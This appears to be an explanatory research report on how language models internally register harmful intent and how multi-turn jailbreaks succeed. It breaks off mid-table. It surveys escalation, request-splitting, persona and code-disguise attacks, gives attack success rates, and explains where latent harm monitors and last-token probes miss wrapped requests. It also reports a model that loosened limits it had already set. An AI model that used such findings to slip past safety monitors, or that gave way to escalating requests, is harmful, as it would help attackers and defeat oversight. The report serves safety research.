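# How a language model's judgment of user intent forms over a conversation

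## What does it mean for a model to judge a user's intent?

Companies train large language models, which are programs that continue text, to act as chat assistants that help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. The model therefore has to tell the two apart at some point between the user's message and the reply. Researchers look for that distinction in the numbers the model computes as it processes each word. When they write that a model "judges" a request to be harmful, they usually mean that these numbers differ in a regular way between harmful and benign requests, which doesn't require the model to hold beliefs.

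The difference can take time to appear, because a conversation may run to dozens of messages and a question that looks innocent alone can turn out to be part of a harmful request. When and where to measure the model's judgment depends on how the model processes text.

### How a conversation becomes numbers

Models work on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list with information from earlier tokens. The list for "bat", for instance, may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came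 earlier.

The list of numbers that represents one token at one layer is a hidden state. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the state of token t at layer l as a running total:

state(t, l) = state(t, l − 1) + attention over tokens 1 to t + output of a small feed-forward network

The small open models that researchers study commonly have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A model of this size produces 16,000 hidden states for a 500-token message, or about 65 million numbers. The model's judgment of the user's intent, if it has one, is a pattern among those numbers.

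A chat is also a sequence of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, the library joins all the messages into one sequence and usually puts control tokens between them to mark who is speaking. Each message by the user or the model is a turn. The markers differ from model to model, even between two chat models built from the same base. After the user's last turn, the library often adds another marker to open the model's turn. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

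The model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, then writes the reply one token at a time, adding each new token to the sequence (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). To avoid repeating work, it stores a key vector and a value vector for every past token at every layer and uses them to compute attention for later tokens.

In a standard model those stored vectors never change. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, point out that a token's key and value contain information only from the text up to that token, and illustrate the cost with the sentence "the old man the boat". Most people first take "man" for a noun and have to go back when they reach the end. The model cannot go back. It computed the state of "man" before "the boat" came into play, and that state stays as it was. (Song and colleagues propose a design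 that does update half of the keys as the text grows, but this is a departure from the standard.)

A model's judgment of harm also changes only in the hidden states of later tokens. Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without the key, and adds in the next sentence that the lock belongs to a neighbour who is away. The hidden states over the first sentence are the same as if the user had gone on to describe being locked out at home. Only the states from "neighbour" onward can carry the difference, so anyone who wants to read the model's judgment has to choose a position at which to read it.

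Two token positions recur in the research: the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own text, and the end-of-turn token, which is the marker after it, where the model is about to reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made this pair influential by showing that harmfulness and refusal are distinct signals that appear at different positions. Researchers define the second position differently, however. Zhao, Huang and colleagues' own summary of their paper defines it as the last token of the whole prompt, after every marker. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) instead uses the marker that closes the user's turn, which in some chat formats comes several tokens earlier. Others, such as Wang, Wei and colleagues, follow neither convention exactly and mainly use the last token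 of the prompt at the last layer.

### From a hidden state to a score

The simplest way to read a property from hidden states is to find a direction in the space of those states along which the property varies. To find it, the researcher averages the hidden states of many harmful cases and subtracts the average for many benign cases.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three harmful requests have the states (4, 5), (5, 6) and (6, 4), and three benign ones have (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The harmful mean is (5, 5) and the benign mean is (2, 1). Their difference, (3, 4), points from the benign group toward the harmful group and is the harmfulness direction. Its length is 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

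To score a new request, the researcher projects its state onto the direction: 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. A state of (3, 4) scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.0. Here are nine new requests, of which the first four are harmful:

| Request | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| B (harmful) | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| C (harmful) | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| D (harmful) | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
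| P (benign) | (3, 2) | 3.4 |
| Q (benign) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| R (benign) | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| S (benign) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| T (benign) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

A common measure of a detector's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. Four harmful and five benign requests make 20 pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in every pair except D against P. The AUROC is therefore 19/20, or 0.95, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect.

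A working system also needs a threshold above which it flags a request. With a threshold of 2.5, it flags all four harmful requests but also P, one of the five benign ones, which gives a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but the system then misses D, which is harmful. The AUROC is 0.95 in both cases because it depends only on the ranking.

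The gap between the two measures matters in practice because most requests to a public service are harmless. A false-positive rate of 1% on a million harmless requests means 10,000 false alarms. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts, then tested the detectors on 647 harmful requests. One detector that reads hidden states had an AUROC of 0.91 on indirectly worded versions of those requests, but at that threshold it flagged only 43% of them, and only 21% of the ones the model was willing to answer.

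Raw scores have no natural unit, so Karne expresses them in standard deviations of the benign pool. The five benign scores in the table average 1.8 and have a standard deviation of roughly 1, so request B scores more than four standard deviations above the benign average.

The direction depends on the choice of examples as much as on the arithmetic. If the harmful examples mention chemistry more often than the benign ones, the difference of means will partly be a chemistry direction. To avoid this, Husieva and Alvarez build their directions from 100 harmful and 100 benign goals matched in pairs by topic, so that the topic largely cancels in the subtraction. Researchers disagree about whether this matching is enough or whether the readings still follow words that are merely correlated with harm.

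A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe takes as input one hidden state per token from a single layer in the middle of the model. The simplest probe multiplies each state by a list of weights, much as a projection does, and averages the results over all the tokens. A standard function then turns the average into a number between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states.

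A difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups, whereas training a probe adjusts its weights step by step to reduce errors on labelled examples. A trained probe can therefore learn to discount a number that varies widely within both groups. A probe can also be nonlinear. In the table, request D at (2, 2) lies on the straight line between two benign requests, R at (0, 2) and P at (3, 2), so no straight boundary can separate D from both. A curved boundary could, though with only nine examples it might well be fitting a chance pattern.

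Papers don't all use "probe" and "direction" in the same way. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, uses "probe" for a normalised difference of means, which this report calls a direction. It is worth checking which of the two a paper computed.

### What papers call intent

The meaning of a direction or probe depends on the labels of the examples used to derive it, and an "intent" label can record at least three different things.

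The first sense of intent is what the user wants. A locksmith and a burglar can type the same question, and no one can tell from the text which of them is asking. Datasets about intent in this sense have to rely on what the prompt reveals about it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same and only the framing of the purpose changes, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) keeps a human annotation of intent separate from the harm label, but the annotator still has to infer the intent from the text.

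Another label records whether the request is harmful, which depends on its wording and what it asks for. This can differ from whether the user means harm. A novelist may ask for something dangerous out of curiosity, and someone with bad plans may start with a question that anyone could ask. Annotation guides often don't separate the two. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has annotators weigh the likely intent and the potential consequences together and record the result as a single category, "malicious request".

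Whether the reply is harmful is a separate question, which depends on the model as well as the user. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) labels conversations for "intent", an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and separately for "content", harmful material that appears in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the conversation has intent but no content. The reverse can happen when a user asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to be full of abuse. Both labels apply to the whole conversation because an attack may build up over several turns.

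Most of the datasets in common use have labels for the harmfulness of the prompt or of the reply. *WildGuard* (2024), a paper on moderation tools, lists several of them. ToxicChat (2,853 test prompts) and OpenAI's moderation dataset (1,680) have labels for the prompt, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF have labels for the reply, and HarmBench has some of each.

These labels are poor substitutes for one another. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and compared each prompt's label with the label on each reply. The two labels agreed in 50.46% of 41,944 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.06. Most of the disagreement came from prompts that were labeled malicious but received safe replies. About 53% of the prompts were labeled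 malicious, but only 8.5% of all prompts (509) drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven.

The 50% figure probably overstates the gap because the malicious label means different things in different source datasets. In some it marks a harmful instruction, and in others it marks a prompt injection, an attempt to override the model's instructions that may not ask for anything dangerous. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that a detector trained on replies and one trained on prompts measure different things, even if both papers call the result "intent".

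Whether a model refuses is also not a reliable measure of whether it recognized the user's intent. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first test whether a model can state the high-level intent behind a prompt, then look at how it responds to the same prompt. They find that the response can still follow the surface wording after the model has recovered the intent. Scoring only the final reply would make this failure look like a lack of understanding.

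### When is a judgment settled?

A judgment can form on three scales. The first is within a single token, where it can form across the model's layers. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) on a related property, the truth of a statement. A classifier on the states at layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The middle layers were the most informative. In later layers, the information was either gone or no longer in a form that a linear classifier could use.

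The next scale is the sequence of tokens as the model reads a request and writes its answer, and the longest is the sequence of turns. Husieva and Alvarez note that a single prompt offers one obvious thing to measure, whereas in a long conversation the harm may lie in the current message, an earlier one or the accumulated history. They therefore take readings at eight layers, two token positions and successive turns, with and without the preceding conversation. Two papers that disagree about when a model "recognises" harm may simply have measured at different layers, token positions or turns.

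A settled judgment is a reading of the request that further context is no longer likely to change much. There is more than one way to measure this.

Once a conversation is finished, a researcher can identify the turn at which the model's judgment settled. Suppose the scores after each of five turns are 1.4, 5.0, 2.0, 6.0 and 6.3, and the threshold is 4. The score first rises above the threshold at turn 2, falls below it at turn 3, and stays above it from turn 4 on, so the judgment settled at turn 4. A live system at turn 2 has only the first two scores, which don't show that the score is about to fall.

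Another method is to cut many examples short and measure how much accuracy is lost. Mishra and colleagues did this with replies, giving text classifiers the first 10%, 20% and so on of each one. They measured performance with AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between catching more harmful cases and keeping a high proportion of flagged cases harmful. It suits data where harmful cases are rare. After 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their AUPRC on complete replies. However, this is an average over thousands of replies, so it can hide the few that turn harmful late. The cut-offs are also percentages of the full length, which isn't known in a live system until the reply ends.

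The version closest to the definition uses the probability, given everything up to the present token, that the final score will differ from the current one by more than some margin. A researcher could estimate this probability from many past conversations with similar beginnings, and call the judgment settled once it falls below, say, 5%. But it is hard to decide which conversations count as similar, because ordinary users and attackers continue a conversation in different ways, and an attacker chooses the next message based on how the last one went. A judgment that is settled for ordinary users may be far from settled for attackers.

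A judgment can also settle on the wrong answer. Request D's score could stay at 2.8, below a threshold of 4, until the end of the conversation and still be wrong.

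## How much more often do models fail when a harmful request is spread over several turns?

In most published tests, models comply with harmful requests more often when the request is spread over several turns than when it arrives in one message, sometimes several times as often. Part of this gap arises because attackers get more tries over several turns and because some judges count weak answers as successes, so the published figures probably overstate the effect of the turns themselves.

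### What counts as a multi-turn jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce something it would normally refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker does this through a series of messages that may each look harmless. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review 45 published methods and describe them all as a loop between an attacker, a target model and a judge. The attacker starts with a harmful goal T and a budget of N turns. At each turn t:

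reply(t) = model(message(t), history(t − 1))

history(t) = history(t − 1) + message(t) + reply(t)

score(t) = judge(reply(t), T)

The judge is usually another language model, which scores how fully the reply achieves the goal. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold at any turn up to N.

Suppose the judge scores replies from 1 to 5, and the model's first five replies score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. With a threshold of 5, the attack succeeds at turn 5 if the budget is eight turns, but fails if the budget is four. With a threshold of 3, it succeeds at turn 4 under either budget, although the model's replies are the same in every case.

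The number of turns can also understate how many messages the attacker sends. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the attacker can rewrite a message several times within one turn, guided by a judge's score for the last reply. The attacker moves to the next turn when the score beats the best so far or the rewrites run out. With ten turns and three rewrites per turn, the attacker can send up to 40 messages, counting the original message in each turn.

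The methods fall into a few kinds, and many combine more than one. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless requests and moves toward the goal in small steps, so that the earlier turns make the later ones look reasonable. Other attackers split the goal into parts that each look harmless, then combine the answers. In adaptive planning, the attacker (often another language model) changes its approach based on the target's responses and may explore several conversations at once.

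Li and colleagues point out that the kind of attack determines where a defender could find the evidence of harm. When an attacker escalates gradually, the evidence is in the conversation as a whole, but if the attacker spreads the parts of a harmful request over separate sessions, no single conversation contains it.

### The measured gap

Early results suggested a very large gap, but some of it may be due to who wrote the attacks rather than the number of turns. *M2S* (2025), a paper on condensing multi-turn jailbreaks into one message, cites 2024 work in which skilled people using several turns succeeded on over 70% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Single messages written by programs had single-digit success rates against strong defences.

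*GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports a quick check by Promptfoo, a testing vendor, on the day OpenAI released the model. Harmful requests succeeded 4.3% of the time with no jailbreak technique, 61.0% with single-message jailbreaks, and 78.5% with multi-turn jailbreaks. Most of the increase therefore came from techniques that fit in one message, and using several turns added 17.5 percentage points.

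Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports child safety results for both single messages and multi-turn conversations. The model gave a harmless reply to 99.90% of harmful single-message requests, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of multi-turn conversations. Four other Claude models scored 99.95% to 100% on single messages and 86% to 89% over several turns. In the multi-turn test, an older Claude model plays the user, following a persona and tactics that policy experts wrote.

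In the single-message test, the model fails if its one reply helps with the harm. In the multi-turn test, every reply has to be appropriate under a topic-specific rubric, so a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. Extra chances alone are unlikely to explain the gap, though. If each reply had a 0.10% chance of failing, a conversation with ten replies would fail about 1% of the time, not 16%. Either the earlier turns made each reply more likely to fail or the rubric was stricter, and the published figures don't separate the two.

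These tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards normally used with the model. With safeguards on, Fable 5.1 was much harder to break. Anthropic reports that the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against the model in chat, using 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). The attacker got useful information on two queries, both dual-use.

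Small open models without extra protection fail much more often. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with 120 harmful goals. The attacks had an average success rate of 74.9%, judged using GPT-5.2 and each attack's own scoring scheme.

### Retries and lenient judges

If a test counts an attack as successful when any attempt works, the success rate rises with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so the chance that at least one works is 65%. With 20 attempts, that chance rises to 88%.

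How much retrying helps depends on how the 10% success rate is spread across requests. If one request in ten always works and the others never do, the rate stays at 10% however often the attacker retries. If half the requests have a 20% chance of working on each try and the other half never work, ten tries raise the rate to about 45%. The single-try rate therefore isn't enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

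OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes multi-turn tests in which attackers adapt to the model's answers and get n attempts. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would get through 100 of them only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models, against attackers quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't separate out multi-turn attacks.

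Attack budgets vary widely between tests. One of Anthropic's automated attackers can make 400 calls to the model and rewind the conversation to an earlier point when an approach fails. The smallest budget in *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is ten exchanges.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how much such choices matter. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench goals, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also rescored the results so that an attack counted as successful only if three different judges agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-5, in percent:

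| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| Average | 53.6 | 36.6 | 23.1 | 14.6 |

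The smaller budget lowers the average by 17 points, and stricter judging lowers it by 31. Foot-In-The-Door keeps most of its successes with fewer tries but loses almost all of them when three judges have to agree, which suggests that many were borderline answers. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, hardly depends on the budget.

Under both restrictions, Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3% of the goals with GPT-4o and 63.5% with Llama-3-70B, so not all of the success came from how it was measured. But all five attacks use several turns, so these results don't show how often a single message would have succeeded under the same rules.

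### Do the turns themselves matter?

To answer this, a test has to compare an escalating conversation with one that is about as long but doesn't escalate. Li and colleagues did this with four models. They asked for the harmful content directly, repeated the request with small changes of wording after each refusal, or led up to it gradually from safe topics. These are the success rates, in percent:

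| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repeating the request adds 2 to 6 points. Escalation adds another 35 to 59, which is good evidence that it does more than give the attacker extra tries.

I would be a mistake to take the whole difference at face value, however.

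The repeated requests come in the same conversation, where the model's earlier refusals may make another refusal more likely. An attacker who opens a new conversation for each try makes more nearly independent attempts and could succeed much more often.

The size of the gap may also depend on the judge. The escalation in this test follows the Foot-In-The-Door method, whose success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. If escalating conversations produce more borderline answers than direct requests do, a lenient judge will widen the gap.

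In a second experiment, Li and colleagues varied the preliminary questions before the final harmful request. The questions rose steadily in severity, stayed mild throughout or came in random order. On Llama-3, the attack success rates were 82%, 46% and 48%, respectively. On two versions of Vicuna, an older open model, mild questions worked as well as rising ones (96% and 100%), while the rates for random order were only 24% and 28%. Every condition had the same number of turns, so the number of turns can't explain these differences.

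Attacks can also succeed late in the conversation. When severity rose evenly over four stages, the success rate on Llama-3 was 0% at the first stage, 2% at the second, 60% at the third and 68% at the fourth. A test that stopped after two stages would have found almost no failures.

Over several turns, the attacker can also learn from the model's replies. When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks, the method of writing the messages made the most difference. In the two attacks that did best overall under the strict rules, Crescendo and X-Teaming, the attacker writes each message after seeing the target's earlier replies.

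Gong and colleagues tested the role of feedback by rewording the target's replies to mislead the attacker's judge without changing what the replies meant. Rewording only the first reply substantially lowered X-Teaming's success on GPT-4o. This suggests that some of the advantage of a conversation comes from the attacker learning which requests the model will comply with, which needn't involve any change in how the model reads a given request.

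### Did the model miss the harm or go along with it?

A harmful reply doesn't show whether the model missed the harm or saw it and helped anyway.

Sometimes the model had so little evidence of harmful intent that even a perfect reader of each conversation might have found nothing to refuse. Anthropic describes a test in which the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known software vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into defensive or educational requests that the usage policy allows, and never showed the model the target or the overall objective. The safeguards blocked requests that did state the objective. Four of the ten sessions led to a working exploit, and in each, a weaker second model supplied critical steps.

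Other failures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before it had established the user's intent, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. In the second case, the model seems to have recognized the problem and given in, but the later turns may also have changed how it interpreted the request.

Safety instructions can change how a model responds without any change to the model. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds standing safety instructions, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 100% of the multi-turn child safety conversations, up from 84% without the prompt. With those instructions, the model could evidently detect that something was wrong in the conversations it had previously failed. It is unclear whether the prompt helped it detect the harm or only made it more likely to refuse when it could already detect the harm.

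Miah and colleagues got a similar improvement by training Llama-3.1-8B to write out both a benign and an adversarial interpretation of the conversation before each reply. The average success rate of the seven attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best existing defence they tested, and the model still complied with 93.3% of requests in tests of over-refusal. But the training changed the model, so the result doesn't show what the original model had detected when it complied with harmful requests. Finding that out would require examining the original model's hidden states just before the harmful reply and measuring harmfulness and refusal separately.

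## At what point in reading a request does the model register harm?

By the last word of a request, the hidden states of most tested models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The signal that predicts a refusal appears a few tokens later, at the markers that close the user's turn. The pattern is clearest for short, plainly worded requests. When an attacker surrounds the same request with other text, a detector that reads only one token often misses the harm. The layer where harm is easiest to detect also varies, and detecting subtle distinctions seems to require later layers.

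### Harm at the last word, refusal at the marker

The best-known evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who noticed that a model's refusals depend partly on the markers after the user's text. Those markers are the same for every request, so they add no information about what the user asked. The model has read the whole request by the last instruction token, yet something relevant to refusal seems to happen between that token and the end-of-turn token.

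Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference between those two groups could reflect either the harm or the refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions. They sorted plain requests, without jailbreak techniques, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The two ordinary groups (harmful and refused, harmless and answered) gave them two clusters of hidden states. They then measured which cluster each exceptional group lay closer to:

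| Exceptional group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the end-of-turn token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

A harmful request that the model goes on to answer still resembles other harmful requests at the last instruction token, but at the end-of-turn token it resembles the other requests that the model answers.

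Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and also checked the markers and the last few tokens of the text. The last instruction token was the only position where both exceptional groups fell on the side that matches their harmfulness in every model. The model has usually read almost the entire request a token or two earlier, so the clean split seems to depend on the exact token and not just on how much the model has read.

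Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the clusters. The model may misjudge the exceptional requests by the time it reaches the end-of-turn token. It would then answer a harmful request because it judged the request harmless, and the states at that token would still be sorted by perceived harm. To rule this out, researchers have to change the signals and observe the effect.

### Steering and the reply inversion test

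Steering means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, then checking how the reply changes. The harmfulness direction is the difference of means at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction comes from the end-of-turn token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so the harmfulness and refusal directions are weakly related but far from identical.

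Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so ordinary steering can't show that the directions mean different things. The reply inversion test gets around this by making the answer that signals harm the opposite of a refusal:

1. The researcher takes a request, such as one about making a cake.
2. After the request comes a question about whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
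3. Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a harmful request. (One sentence in the online summary of the paper has these the wrong way round.)
4. The researcher steers the model along one of the directions and checks whether the answer changes.

These are the typical answers:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
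| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model perceives the request, while the refusal direction mainly triggers words of refusal.

One reader objected that answering "No" to a question about harm isn't a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer at all. If the refusal direction only produces "No", the reader argued, this may undermine the claim that it controls refusal. The authors confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers. They replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce refusal words whose meaning depends on the context. They added that without the two fixed answers the results might be mixed, with the model sometimes declining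 and sometimes saying something like "No". They left open whether models represent the idea of declining, as opposed to a set of refusal words.

The main result holds despite the objection. The harmless request is a weak test of the refusal direction because the model already says "No" without steering. The harmful request is more informative, because steering along the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the model denies that a harmful request could cause harm. A direction that represented harmfulness would not do that. Steering along the harmfulness direction produces "Certainly", which is not a refusal word. The two directions clearly have different effects, although it's less clear what the refusal direction represents.

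### Does the split hold in other models?

The largest retest covers 15 open models from four developers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. They take the prompts that exactly one of two models, A and B, refuses. On those prompts, π(A) is the AUROC with which a harm score read from A predicts A's own refusals, and π(B) is the same for B. Their statistic is:

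Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Suppose both models' scores reflect the same reading of the text, and this shared score ranks the prompts A refuses above the prompts B refuses 70% of the time. It then ranks the prompts B refuses higher the other 30% of the time, so Π is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each model's score follows its own decision instead, both rates can be above 0.5. With rates of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, Π is 0.3.

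The median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last token of the prompt. For comparison, the model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal word gives 0.45. The harm reading at the last instruction token is therefore nearly independent of what the particular model will do, though not completely, since 0.04 is reliably above zero. This near-independence strongly supports Zhao and colleagues' account.

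It doesn't follow that a model registers harm in every jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally lower the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stays high for some of them. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, recovered the two directions in five model families and looked more closely at three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
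|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Stays active | Falls |
| Rewriting the request in other terms | Falls | Stays active |
| Disguising the request as code | Falls | Falls |

Only the persona attack is consistent with a model that registers the harm and answers anyway. When the model finishes reading a request disguised as code, the request looks much like a benign one, and a harmfulness signal emerges only once the model is writing. The rewriting attack is puzzling because it succeeds even though the refusal signal is active. These readings come from one layer (27 of 32) and one attack method of each kind, so they show that the three patterns exist but not how common they are.

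*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why refusal would gather at a formatting marker. In the four models tested, the hidden states at the marker where the model is about to reply varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. At tokens inside the text, the figure was above 33 in the three models with a published comparison. The marker is always the same token, so little may vary there except what the model is about to do.

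Training history supports the same conclusion. In OLMo-3, whose developers publish intermediate versions, a representation of moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, before the model learned to chat, but the refusal direction had not. Its cosine similarity with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was only 0.155, so later training built most of it. Chat markers also acquire their role in this later training, which could explain why refusal forms there, though nobody has shown that it does.

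Cosines at the marker position are also harder to interpret because it has so few effective dimensions that unrelated directions can look similar by chance. In OLMo-3, a cosine between two directions at that token would have to exceed about 0.41 to stand out from chance, compared with a few hundredths in the full space.

The difference between the positions seems to persist in multi-turn attacks. Husieva and Alvarez found that directions from the instruction tokens usually separated harmful from benign conversations better than directions from the marker that follows them.

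### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It stores the average harmful state and the average harmless state at the last instruction token of every layer. For a new request it computes:

score = average over layers of [cos(state, harmful mean) − cos(state, harmless mean)]

It flags the request if the score is zero or higher, meaning that the state points more nearly toward the harmful average.

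Cosines ignore length, so this score can rank requests differently from a projection. In the earlier two-number example, the harmful request D at (2, 2) had a lower projection score than the benign request P at (3, 2). Latent Guard would flag D, whose cosine is 1.00 with the harmful mean, (5, 5), and 0.95 with the benign mean, (2, 1). It would pass P, whose cosine is 0.98 with the harmful mean and 0.99 with the benign mean. But it would also flag the benign request S at (1, 1), because S points in the same direction as D.

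Zhao and colleagues report that, on Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. It did about as well or better on the other kinds of jailbreak. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, which suggests that such training alters a model's refusals more than its recognition of harm.

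However, the 75% is the share of harmful prompts caught. It doesn't show how many harmless prompts with similar wording Latent Guard would flag. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested Latent Guard on 2,248 prompts with misleading wording: harmful requests in slang, technical terms or persuasive framing, and harmless ones with alarming words or jailbreak-style wrapping. Its median AUROC was 0.62. A simple classifier that counts words and doesn't use the model reached 0.75. Training Latent Guard on 2,000 examples per class instead of 100 raised its score only to about 0.65.

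They then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, about one in twenty. These are the median shares of harmful prompts caught:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 23% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's formula, last token of the prompt | 44% |

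Latent Guard as published does worse than checking whether the model refuses. The 15 models in the retest don't include Qwen2, so the retest doesn't directly contradict the 75% figure, but it makes it very unlikely that Latent Guard is generally better than Llama Guard 3.

The same formula works best at the last token of the prompt, where it largely reflects the model's own decision about whether to answer. That makes it a poor independent check, because a request the model will readily answer tends to score low. Some of its lead is also an artefact, because the researchers counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. In a separate audit of 135 harmful prompts that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals worded differently.

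### What a last-token reading misses

Many safety probes read a single hidden state at the end of the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied such probes from SafeSwitch, a system in which the probe determines whether a second safety stage runs. If the probe misses a harmful request, nothing later in the system can catch it.

Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and benign prompts only. The test used harmful requests that the probes hadn't seen, either alone or inside published jailbreak templates, for a total of 900 wrapped prompts. It also used benign prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Here are the shares flagged, in percent, including those for a sequence model that reads all the user's tokens:

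| Model | Plain harmful, last token | Wrapped harmful, last token | Wrapped harmful, sequence model | Benign, last token | Benign, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
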